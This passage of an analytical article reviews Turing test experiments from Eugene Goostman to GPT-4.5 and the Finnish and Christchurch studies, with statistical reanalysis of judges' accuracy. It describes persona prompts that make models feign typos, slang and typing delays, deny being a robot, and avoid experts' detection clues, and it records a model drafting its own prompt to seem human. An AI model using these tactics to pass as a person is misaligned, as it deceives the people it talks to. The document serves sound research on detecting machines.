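In the two other conversations, 61% and 53% of readers agreed with the contest judge that the hidden person was a machine. Some people evidently write like programs. When asked about her areas of personal confidence, the woman had answered "Words." Shah and Henry suggest that boredom or tiredness makes people terse. But their percentages can't be generalized to ordinary conversations, because they picked the transcripts in which judges were most clearly wrong and talked to readers about the film *I, Robot* beforehand.

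Judges may not notice when they mistake a machine for a person or a person for a machine. *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) discusses judges from the 2008 Loebner contest who wrote a paper about their own verdicts. In their paper, the judges assumed that they had identified everyone correctly, but they had made both kinds of mistake and were right less than 56% of the time.

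### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

On 6 and 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a larger test at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each played five games of five minutes, typing to one person and one program side by side. They could discuss anything as long as they were polite. Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, was the most successful of the five programs.

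In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human and was the first program to pass the Turing test. But the 33% included judges who were unsure. After each game, judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure. *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) reproduces the ten conversations in which Eugene succeeded. Six of the judges called it human, and four were unsure. The paper also reports the verdicts on the people in the same games.

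| | Eugene called human | Unsure about Eugene | Eugene called machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person called human** | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| **Unsure about the person** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Person called machine** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Twenty percent of judges called Eugene human, while 77% said the same of the person in the other window. Three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, 20 did the opposite, and seven gave both the same verdict. If the judges had been forced to choose between the two, we can estimate that they would have picked Eugene between 10% and 33% of the time, well short of 50%. The exact figure depends on the seven who gave the same verdict, and would have been about 22% if they had split evenly.

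The organisers claimed a pass because they read Turing's forecast as a 30% pass mark. They counted any judge who failed to call Eugene a machine as having made a wrong identification. They considered this strict because they left out three more judges who identified Eugene but not the person, which would have raised the figure to 43%. They also stressed that an independent team had checked the scores and that judges could choose their own topics, unlike those in Boston in 1991. Singh's *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release* printed a defence from Shah, who gave Eugene's earlier scores as 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. On the organisers' reading, Eugene passed in 2014 by fooling one or two more judges than before.

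Critics rejected the 30% rule. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that he thought Turing's sample dialogue about Mr Pickwick and Christmas much more important than any percentage. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* collects further objections, several of them from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. One is that five minutes is too short. Another is that, by the organisers' standard, PARRY had already passed in 1972 by fooling 48% of psychiatrists. That figure seems to be garbled, since in Colby and Hilf's report 48% is the share of computer scientists who answered correctly. The objection also omits that those experts only read transcripts.

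The short time limit could put people at a disadvantage against a fast chatbot. In one game, Eugene answered four messages, each within 12 seconds. The person in the other window took about 50 seconds over each answer and managed only two before time ran out. The judge called Eugene human and the person a machine. Warwick and Shah found that conversations with people were substantially shorter on average, and they often describe Eugene's as richer. A judge could have treated Eugene's speed as a sign that it was a machine, but the person also had little time to show they were human.

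The character broke no rules, although critics also said it bent them, and Turing's game expects the machine to pretend. But volunteers of all ages and backgrounds are a poor baseline for a foreign boy of 13. A better experiment would have compared Eugene with real Ukrainian 13-year-olds typing in English. Eugene's 20% would look more impressive if judges called many of them machines. If judges recognised nearly all of them as human, the character would excuse less than its creators hoped.

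### Cleverbot at Guwahati

Cleverbot, a program by Rollo Carpenter, scored much higher in a much looser test at the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India, in September 2011. Skeptical Science's *Bot tricks people into thinking it is human* quotes New Scientist's account of the event. Thirty volunteers each typed for four minutes, half of them to Cleverbot and half to a person, while an audience watched on large screens. Volunteers and audience then rated how human the replies were. Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the people 63.3%.

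IOL's *A computer that's as clever as a human* took Cleverbot's score of 59.3% to mean that 59.3% of voters thought it was human. But according to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*, voters gave ratings from 0 to 10, and anything above 5 counted as a pass. So the score appears to be an average rating of about 5.9, which is possible even if very few voters were convinced. The human participants averaged only about 6.3, so close to the middle of the scale that a program could come within about 0.4 points of them without being very convincing.

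Most of the 1,334 votes presumably came from the audience, who couldn't ask their own questions. If half of the volunteers talked to Cleverbot, all the votes on it were based on the same fifteen conversations.

Cleverbot also had an advantage with this kind of scoring. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* explains that it searches its records of past conversations for a reply people once gave to a similar message. A single reply can look human because a human wrote it. When a questioner follows up, though, the next reply comes from somebody else's conversation and may not fit with the first.

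At the Royal Society in 2014, where judges asked the questions and gave a verdict on each witness, only 7% failed to identify Cleverbot as a machine. The program may have differed between the two events, but such a large gap is probably due more to the procedure. According to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), Carpenter himself claimed that the earlier result showed an ability to imitate intelligence, not the presence of it.

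### Characters that excuse failure

PARRY posed as a patient, Weintraub's program as a joker, and Eugene as a foreign child. *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions that the 1998 Loebner winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. We would accept a bad answer from any of these people, as we would from ELIZA's therapist. Eugene's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

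Shieber calls the method "PARRY's finesse". He quotes Weizenbaum, who mocked PARRY in 1974 by announcing a model of an autistic child that responded to everything with silence, so it ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. Judges couldn't tell the model from such a child, because neither would give them any answers to compare.

If a judge accepts the excuse that a witness is a boy writing in a foreign language, odd replies become much weaker evidence that the witness is a program. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program gives an odd reply 60% of the time, an ordinary adult 5%, and such a boy 40%, and that each reply is independent of the others. Three odd replies in a row are then about 1,700 times as likely from the program as from the adult (0.6³ ÷ 0.05³), but only about 3.4 times as likely from the program as from the boy (0.6³ ÷ 0.4³).

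The judge shouldn't simply accept it, since few hidden humans will be foreign boys. If 2% of them are, and the rest are ordinary adults, the three replies favour the program by

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.98 \times 0.05^3 + 0.02 \times 0.4^3} \approx 154$$

to one. If 20% are foreign boys, the ratio drops to about 17. So the excuse works better when judges have reason to expect such a person, and the organisers sometimes gave them one. Colby and Hilf's readers knew that the human in each pair was a paranoid patient. The Boston committee accepted whimsy as a topic. At the Royal Society, the organisers warned judges that there might be children among the hidden humans, so that they would be polite.

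Judges also invented their own excuses for Eugene's poor English. Of the six who called Eugene human, four marked it as a non-native speaker of English, but only one of these had read that it came from Ukraine. The other three apparently inferred from its broken English that it was foreign.

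## Can judges pick out the machine today?

Eugene Goostman needed a character whose faults would excuse its bad answers. A language model can answer almost any question sensibly, but by default its replies are long, polite and well-informed, and few people write that way when they chat with a stranger. Most tests since 2023 have therefore measured a language model together with instructions on how to seem ordinary.

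### The two-party tests

AI21 Labs, a company that makes language models, ran the largest of these tests as an online game, described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023). More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so a typical chat contained only four or five messages from each side. Players recognised people 73% of the time and bots 60%.

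Players therefore called bots human in 40% of games with bots, which gives a d′ of z(0.73) − z(0.40), or about 0.87, a moderate ability to tell bots from people. Jannai and colleagues highlighted the overall accuracy of 68% because Turing had forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. But the 68% includes games between two people, and Turing's judges would have had five minutes and a person to compare the machine with. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) dismisses the game as "a very simple version of the Turing test", in which people do badly.

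The game probably did make its bots seem more convincing than they were. In their 2023 web test, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the prompts that AI21 had published, and judges who had up to five minutes called it human in only 21% of 43 games. The extra time may have helped them, although these judges were also more inclined to answer "AI" in general.

Jones and Bergen recruited participants for their 2024 experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 402 judges played one game against a randomly chosen witness. The judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 50%, real people in 67% and ELIZA in 22%. This gives a d′ of 0.34 for telling GPT-4 from real people and 1.21 for telling ELIZA from real people.

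GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well, given that it had fooled judges in only 14% of 28 games in 2023 with an earlier version of the same prompt. ELIZA and real people scored almost the same in both years, so the judges hadn't just become more trusting. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 in the meantime, and Jones and Bergen had revised the prompt. Either change could explain the improvement.

A d′ of 0.34 is small but not zero. The formula from the first section predicts that judges forced to choose between GPT-4 and a person would have picked GPT-4 as the human only about 40% of the time.

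### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges compare a person and a machine directly in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, and randomly assigned each participant to be a judge or a human witness. In each game, a judge messaged a human witness and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was human and gave a confidence rating and a reason. Participants played 1,023 games, so if about half of the participants were judges, each judge gave about seven verdicts.

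The machines were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three models received a basic prompt that told them little more than that they were in a Turing test. In other games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the persona prompt asked them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

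To convert each win rate into d′, we can turn round the earlier formula for a forced choice:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{accuracy})$$

Judges who faced ELIZA were right 77% of the time. Since z(0.77) is about 0.74, their d′ was about 1.04.

| Machine | Win rate | Judges' accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
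| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |

The d′ for GPT-4.5 with a persona happens to be the same size as the d′ for *Human or Not?*, but with the opposite sign. The judges who talked to GPT-4.5 saw as large a difference between human and machine as the players of *Human or Not?* did, but mostly drew the wrong conclusion from it.

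Llama's 56% is a weaker result because it was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. The judges may have been unable to tell Llama from a person, but they may also not have been trying, or the chat window may have hidden useful evidence. The researchers included ELIZA to rule out these other explanations. If judges had also picked ELIZA over the person half the time, we could learn very little from Llama's score. Since they picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, most were paying attention, and five minutes was long enough to expose a crude program.

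ELIZA is easy to catch, though. A judge may notice that it keeps turning statements into questions but still fail to recognise a machine that writes fluently. GPT-4o is a harder test because it writes excellent English. Judges caught it slightly more often than they caught ELIZA, so they could recognise a modern language model when little was done to disguise it.

The 73% depends less on this check, because an insensitive experiment pushes a machine's win rate towards 50%, not well past it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that a machine should never do better than people at this game, so the best possible score is 50%. A perfect copy of a human witness would indeed win half the time. A machine can win more often only if it fits the judges' idea of a person better than the people do, so a higher score depends on the judges as well as the machine.

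The judges' results also depended partly on the people they were comparing with the chatbot. These were students and paid volunteers, whose only advantage was being human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that judges did slightly better among the students because judge and witness could ask each other about life on campus.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new people from Prolific and raised the time limit to 15 minutes. Dolan reports that GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of its games, Llama won 56%, the same as before, and ELIZA won 17%. The judges' d′ against ELIZA rose to about 1.35, so the extra time may have helped them against a program that repeats itself. Because the time limit and the model changed together, the results don't show that GPT-5 is less convincing than GPT-4.5.

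### What a persona prompt does

About a page of instructions raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen published the full text of a similar prompt from their 2024 experiment. In it, they told GPT-4 that it was young, a little sassy and not trying very hard to convince anyone. They said it typed quickly in lower case, misspelled words, swore occasionally and never used a full sentence when a word or two would do. They also said it was bad at maths and knew only the languages on a list, and they told it not to overdo the slang, particularly at the start.

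The rest of the prompt contained facts that a real participant would know, such as the fee for the study, recent news and the top three songs in the charts. The researchers added a name, an American city and the local time. Their software also delayed each reply by about a third of a second per character, because people can't type a paragraph instantly.

Some of these details counter specific tricks. Players of *Human or Not?* thought they could prove that they were human by mentioning the colour of the screen or the time left on the clock, which a text-only program shouldn't know. Jones and Bergen told GPT-4 that the background was dark, the message bubbles were green and the timer counted down from five minutes. Other players had caught bots that claimed to speak only English but correctly answered messages in another language. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 to say that it didn't recognise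 languages it wasn't supposed to know.

Jones and Bergen had arrived at this prompt by trial and error. For the 2023 web test they built 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and their software assigned more games to the combinations that were doing well. GPT-4's success ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 49.7% with the best. They also made three comparisons in which they changed only the number of spelling mistakes the prompt asked for. The version with more mistakes did better each time. Success rose from 35% to 50% in one comparison, but the other two had either a small difference or very few games. Jones and Bergen then revised the winning prompt after reading transcripts and verdicts, so they had in effect used earlier judges' mistakes to improve the machine that judges met in 2024.

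Passing depends on both the model and the prompt. A good prompt is not enough, since GPT-3.5 did badly with this prompt in 2023. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, thinks the models can appear human but may not be so good at working out what that would take. A model that answers openly as an assistant will resemble the one that won 36% of its games. The 73% figure is more relevant to whether a stranger online could be a machine, because anyone who passes a machine off as a person can also write it a prompt.

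### A Finnish test with a prompt the model wrote

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether a language model could also pass in Finnish, and let the model write its own instructions. Before collecting any data, they registered the prediction that judges would do better than chance, since models learn from much less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

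In May 2026, 36 people completed the test online. Each judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. Judges sent each question to both a person and ChatGPT 5.2, saw the two answers together, and had to say which was human, how certain they were and why. They had to ask at least three questions before the final verdict and had no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It suggested playing a Finnish student or worker between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses incomplete sentences and everyday expressions, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. It also listed things to avoid, including bullet points, balanced arguments and constant friendly encouragement. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

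So by 2026 a model could apparently work out much of how to appear human on its own. This is evidence against Bergen's remark, but it isn't decisive, because researchers still had to ask for the prompt and the model may have learned what to include from published prompts like the 2024 one.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen score such results by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, which gives (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. A score of 0 means the judges did no better or worse than chance, and 1 means every judge was right. Since 0.03 doesn't differ significantly from 0, they concluded that the model had passed.

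With so few games, this is weak evidence that the judges had no skill. They were right in 17 of the 33 games they decided (52%), but their true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 67%. At 67%, their d′ would be above 0.6 and the machine would win only a third of its games, a smaller share than GPT-4.5 won without a persona.

Suppose that Finnish judges really are right 65% of the time. They would need at least 23 correct verdicts out of 33 to show, at the usual standard of significance, that they beat chance. They would reach that number only about 35% of the time. In roughly two experiments out of three, researchers would announce that the machine had passed, even though the judges had a fair amount of skill.

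The Finnish test also had no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could detect a machine. The instruction about length removed a cue judges might have used, although Segersven and Henttonen reasonably point out that a difference in length could have given the machine away for reasons unrelated to Finnish. They note that other versions of the Turing test have had different results, including a stricter one by Temtsin and colleagues (2025), which the model failed.

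### Speech, groups and friends

Most of the experiments above used text. Speech gives judges extra evidence, such as tone and timing, that a persona prompt for text doesn't have to cover. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues and were right 73% of the time overall. They did best with dialogues between a person and a machine, at 84%. Nine AI models given the same task averaged only 45%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

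The Turing test may also be harder for a machine that must pass among several people at once. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone was both witness and judge. The people still sometimes mistook models for humans, but 17 people are too few to show much about how often this happens elsewhere.

Imitating a specific person should be harder than just passing as human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a program to impersonate one of the researchers, using ten years of their private messages. The judges were 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. In 20 rounds, they chatted with both the researcher and the program, and correctly picked the researcher in 13. In another 10 rounds, the program took the researcher's place and a friend imitated the researcher. Judges mistook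 the program for the researcher in 7 of these.

Ten rounds are too few to establish that a program can imitate someone better than that person's friends can. The true rate behind 7 out of 10 could be anything from about 40% to 89%, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both results as only suggestive. The game also assigned each round a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" As in Boston in 1991, the rules kept judges from asking the questions most likely to expose an impostor.

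### The questions judges ask

In the three-party games, most judges made small talk about the witness's day, opinions and feelings. Judges did much the same in 2024, when 36% asked about personal details or daily activities and 25% asked about social or emotional matters. Only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning.

Small talk is a poor way to catch a machine. If a judge asks what the witness did this morning, "slept in lol" is a good answer, and the judge can't check it. In 2023, Jones and Bergen found that questions about daily activities, opinions and the weather were among the least common in games where the judge was right. Players of *Human or Not?* recognised bots about 60% of the time, no better than average, in some 650,000 conversations about personal relationships and 400,000 about opinions and preferences.

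Other questions look more promising. In the 2024 games, judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experiences 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for judges overall. Part of this advantage may come from games with ELIZA, which can't do arithmetic and so is easy to identify with a maths question. Judges also chose their own questions, so those who asked about logic may simply have been better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest assigning strategies to judges to find out whether the questions themselves help.

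*Human or Not?* had enough players for Jannai and colleagues to report, for some strategies, how often players recognised people as well as how often they recognised bots. This comparison, which isn't possible in smaller experiments, lets us separate skill from bias.

| What the player did | People called human | Bots called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 73% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Was extremely polite | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |
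| Talked about social media trends | 80% | 45% | 0.97 |
| Asked for something an AI would refuse | 75% | 35% | 1.05 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76% | 36% | 1.06 |

Extremely polite players recognised only 52% of bots, mostly because they answered "human" more often, whoever they were talking to. They also recognised more people than average, and their d′, which measures how well they told bots from people, is slightly above the overall figure. The same pattern holds for players who talked about social media trends, and Jannai and colleagues noticed that almost any answer about trends seemed human.

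Players who were rude or made forbidden requests were a little better at telling bots from people. Provoking a model may help expose it, since companies train their models to stay polite and refuse certain requests. But all four groups did better than players overall, perhaps because players whose behavior was noticeable enough to classify were trying harder. The differences between the groups are small, and none of these strategies comes close to letting players identify bots reliably.

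### The cues that mislead them

Judges rely heavily on how a witness writes. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts in 2024, 43% concerned style, including spelling, grammar and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the three-party games, they tended to choose as the human a witness who made small typing errors, used slang, didn't know something, or answered directly without sounding formal.

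These judgements make some sense, because anyone who has used ChatGPT has seen it spell correctly, answer politely and know a great deal. A witness who does none of these things doesn't look like ChatGPT. But such behaviour is useful evidence of a human only as long as machines don't imitate it, and a persona prompt can easily make them do so. Some of the bots in *Human or Not?* had instructions to make spelling mistakes. In 26,000 conversations in which spelling came up, players recognised the bot only 55% of the time, compared with the usual 60%.

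Rudeness is another such cue. Players of *Human or Not?* rightly associated it with people, and recognised rude people as human 87% of the time. But they recognised vulgar bots as bots only 52% of the time.

Some judges in the three-party games picked ELIZA as the human because they found it rude, which also helps explain how it can still beat real people. A program that answers every question with another question can easily seem uncooperative, and judges in 2023 had also given uncooperativeness as a reason for thinking that a witness was human. Because modern assistants are so helpful, an unhelpful program now looks less like a machine than it did in 1966. Jannai and colleagues also found that when a bot's message seemed too stupid for an AI, players often decided that it came from a person pretending to be a bot.

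In that game, many people did pretend to be bots. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in human messages, and the players most often mistaken for bots tended to reuse replies that bots had given them. The other players still recognised 75% of the pretenders as human.

The Finnish experiment gives the clearest example of a cue that misled judges. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' explanations into five groups and scored each group the same way as the verdicts, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones.

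| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language, such as grammar, slang and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |

Half of the judges looked first at language, which was the least reliable cue. *Puhekieli*, everyday spoken Finnish, misled judges most. They mentioned it in 23 verdicts and always took it as a sign of a person. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

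In one exchange that the researchers present as typical of this mistake, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what others think. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first answer because it was missing a comma and used *mee*, a colloquial verb form.

If colloquial language were useless as a cue, judges should have been right in about half of the 17 verdicts where they made up their minds. By chance, they would get two or fewer right about once in 850 attempts. Some judges gave more than one verdict, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still not a good explanation. Without these 23 verdicts, judges were right in 64 of the other 119 they decided, or 54%. They may therefore have had a little skill, which was cancelled out by their reliance on colloquial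 language.

The model had been instructed to use everyday expressions, while the human witnesses had received no advice about style. The people who signed up were 37 on average, older than the character the model was playing, and some may have written more carefully than usual because they were taking part in a university study. Informal Finnish was therefore probably a good clue to the machine in these games, and a judge who knew this could have done very well by picking the more formal witness as the human.

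Questions about memories, tastes and feelings worked slightly better than chance, but judges who asked at least one were less confident in their final verdict. Confidence didn't indicate accuracy in the 2024 games either. When judges called GPT-4 human, they were 73% confident on average, and when they were talking to real people, the more confident judges were more often wrong.

People make similar mistakes when they only read a text and can't ask questions. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions like those in dating profiles, job profiles and offers of accommodation. Some were written by people and others by language models, and readers told them apart about as well as they would have by guessing. They tended to think a person had written a text if it used "I" or contractions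 such as "I'm", or mentioned family. The researchers then used these habits to predict which machine-written profiles would seem most human, and readers judged those profiles to be human more often than they did profiles by real people.

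## Do expertise, time or a stricter design make judges harder to fool?

Most of the judges who trusted slang and typing errors had no training, and many had only five minutes. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% therefore measures how well it fooled ordinary people in a short game. Experts might do much better, and so might ordinary people under stricter rules. In one recent experiment, judges with unlimited time were almost never fooled.

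### A stricter game in Christchurch

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions closely at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran two kinds of game, neither with a time limit. In one, the judge typed to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then labelled the two laptops "HUMAN" and "COMPUTER". The other was Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. After exclusions, there were 37 games of each kind, involving 185 people in total, and nobody played twice. Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines, so the researchers turned away people from the computer science and philosophy departments.

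Judges identified the computer in 36 of 37 games (97%), but the man in only 16 of 37 (43%). GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed by Turing's standard, since judges were wrong 3% of the time with the machine and 57% with the man. In a forced choice, 97% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7, compared with about 1.0 for Jones and Bergen's judges against ELIZA. The true accuracy could be as low as 88%, which would still give a d′ of about 1.7.

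The man-woman game's 43% is not reliably different from 50%, so in this experiment Turing's own benchmark and the popular 50% pass mark were nearly the same. Temtsin and colleagues prefer Turing's benchmark because it is closer to his intentions, but admit that their data give no other reason to choose it.

### Why GPT-4-Turbo did so badly

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Machine | Style of the prompt | Time | Judges right |
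|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Formal, with grammatical errors | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 79% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Young, introverted, slangy | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Casual spoken Finnish | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 52% of those who decided |

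Temtsin and colleagues' results give little support to their suspicion that short time limits explain the high win rates in other studies. Only 4 of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. In an earlier experiment they describe, judges had seven minutes and still caught ChatGPT-4 in 9 games out of 10. Across the 74 games, length didn't predict whether the judge was right, but this is a weak check because judges stopped when they felt sure, and they made only one mistake about the computer, so there were almost no errors to predict.

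The Finnish judges had no time limit either, but each asked only five or so questions, so a long game doesn't always include much conversation.

The best evidence that time helps comes from Llama 3.1 with a persona. Among participants from Prolific, its win rate fell from 65% in 5-minute games to 56% in 15-minute games, though that drop could be due to chance. The 5-minute rate for all participants was also 56%, but it included students, who weren't in the longer games. Judges with 15 minutes were still not reliably right. With older models, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) found only a very slight improvement in longer conversations.

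Better judges are an unlikely explanation. The people in the computer games at Christchurch were 22 years old on average and had no special knowledge of AI. In this they were much like the San Diego undergraduates, who were right in only 31% of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona. But the Christchurch judges practised with a dummy chatbot and played under supervision, which may have made them more careful.

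The prompt is a more likely explanation. It instructed GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the university, answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and deny being a robot if asked. Formal writing with frequent errors is an odd combination, and judges already associate formality with ChatGPT. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the game's software added the delay, the answers would have arrived suspiciously fast.

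The researchers had checked the model with a couple of questions and a ten-exchange conversation. Jones and Bergen had compared five prompts and seven models before choosing the persona that won.

The prompt alone can make this much difference. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had 50 students read transcripts of two-party tests, many of them with GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo. The students called GPT-4o human 30% of the time when it had a minimal prompt, 64% when it was told to play a sarcastic, moody character, and 84% when it was told to write informally with many spelling mistakes. They called real people human only 73% of the time.

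The model may matter too, since GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5. Repeating the Christchurch game with the same model and an informal prompt could separate the two explanations. Temtsin and colleagues tested only one model with one prompt. They suggest that other language models might also fail because progress has become incremental, but models with better prompts have since done far better in three-party games.

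They also object that a young character who is bad at maths excuses errors, as Eugene Goostman's did. This is a reasonable objection to calling the winner intelligent, but the judges were still fooled, and the critics' own prompt also asked for errors.

### Experience with chatbots

Jones and Bergen asked judges about their age, knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots, and found no consistent effect of any of these on accuracy. A few other answers predicted accuracy in one population but not in the other. In the Prolific group, for example, accuracy varied with how intelligent judges thought AI was, but among the students it did not.

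This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each participant judged only four games. Someone whose long-run accuracy is 50% will often score 25% or 75% over four games, and this noise hides real differences in skill. If judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.4 with chatbot use, the noise would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.15. That is probably too small to detect in an experiment with 126 students or 158 Prolific workers.

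Rathi and colleagues avoided most of this problem by collecting 50 verdicts from each reader. They too found no significant effect of knowledge of language models or experience with them. With only 50 readers, they could still have missed a moderate effect, but a large one seems unlikely.

Judges in the study also gained little from asking their own questions. Those who held the conversations were right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for students who only read them. Discrimination (d′) was about 0.81 for the judges and 0.69 for the students. In principle, a judge can follow up on a suspicious answer and a reader can't, but judges who mostly make small talk don't use this advantage.

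The clearest difference between groups of judges was that students did better than Prolific workers against all six machines, by 6 to 21 percentage points. The questions they asked don't fully explain this, because the students were more accurate with nearly every type of question. Perhaps the students knew better what a fellow student sounds like.

### Readers who caught almost every article

Much stronger evidence that expertise helps comes from a study of written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave readers non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles.

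The researchers started with five freelancers. Four either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, and they did about as well as guessing. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all four did well.

| | Four readers with little experience | Five frequent users |
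|---|---|---|
| Machine articles identified | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles called machine-written | 52% | 3% |
| d′ | 0.1 | 3.3 |

The inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.03 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.39. They treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew which words ChatGPT overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

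Nine people is a small sample, and frequent use may not be what made the experts good. People who edit for a living read closely and might have done well without ever using ChatGPT. But the result needn't conflict with Jones and Bergen's, because their question about chatbot use doesn't separate people who ask for recipes from people who revise a model's prose all day. The second group has much more reason to notice patterns in that prose.

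Articles are also easier to judge than chats. A typical five-minute game contained only about four messages from each witness. Suppose that each passage of text gives the judge an impression of humanness with a discrimination of d₁, and that the judge adds up the impressions from n passages. The difference between human and machine grows to n times d₁, while independent scatter grows only by a factor of √n, so

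$$d'_n = \frac{n\,d_1}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,d_1$$

If the four messages total 40 words, a 640-word article gives a judge 16 times as much evidence and four times the d′. This would raise a d′ of 0.5 to 2, and an unbiased judge of single texts would be right 84% of the time instead of 60%. The real gain is smaller because writers repeat their habits, so a second use of "crucial" adds less evidence than the first.

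An article also contains evidence that a chat lacks. The experts noticed vaguely optimistic conclusions, examples that always came in threes, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One looked for invented names, which was a good clue because 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone named Emily or Sarah. A witness's short chat message, such as "slept in lol", offers none of these clues. The human articles were professional work from eight publications, so they probably varied less than volunteers' messages do.

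More text only helps readers who interpret it correctly. If d₁ is negative, the formula predicts that a long text will mislead more than a short one. Something similar happened to one of the five experts when Russell and colleagues switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This reader had identified at least 87% of machine articles in earlier rounds but identified only 17% of o1-pro's, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. In the last round, the researchers gave o1-pro a list of the experts' clues and told it to avoid them, and the same reader identified none of its articles.

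The other four still identified between 87% and 100% of the AI-generated articles in that round, though one also mislabelled 23% of the human-written articles as AI-generated. Another expert had relied on words that ChatGPT often uses, and had trouble recognising Claude's writing. Experts evidently have to update their knowledge as models change, and all of the models tested here date from 2024.

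### Knowing the subject

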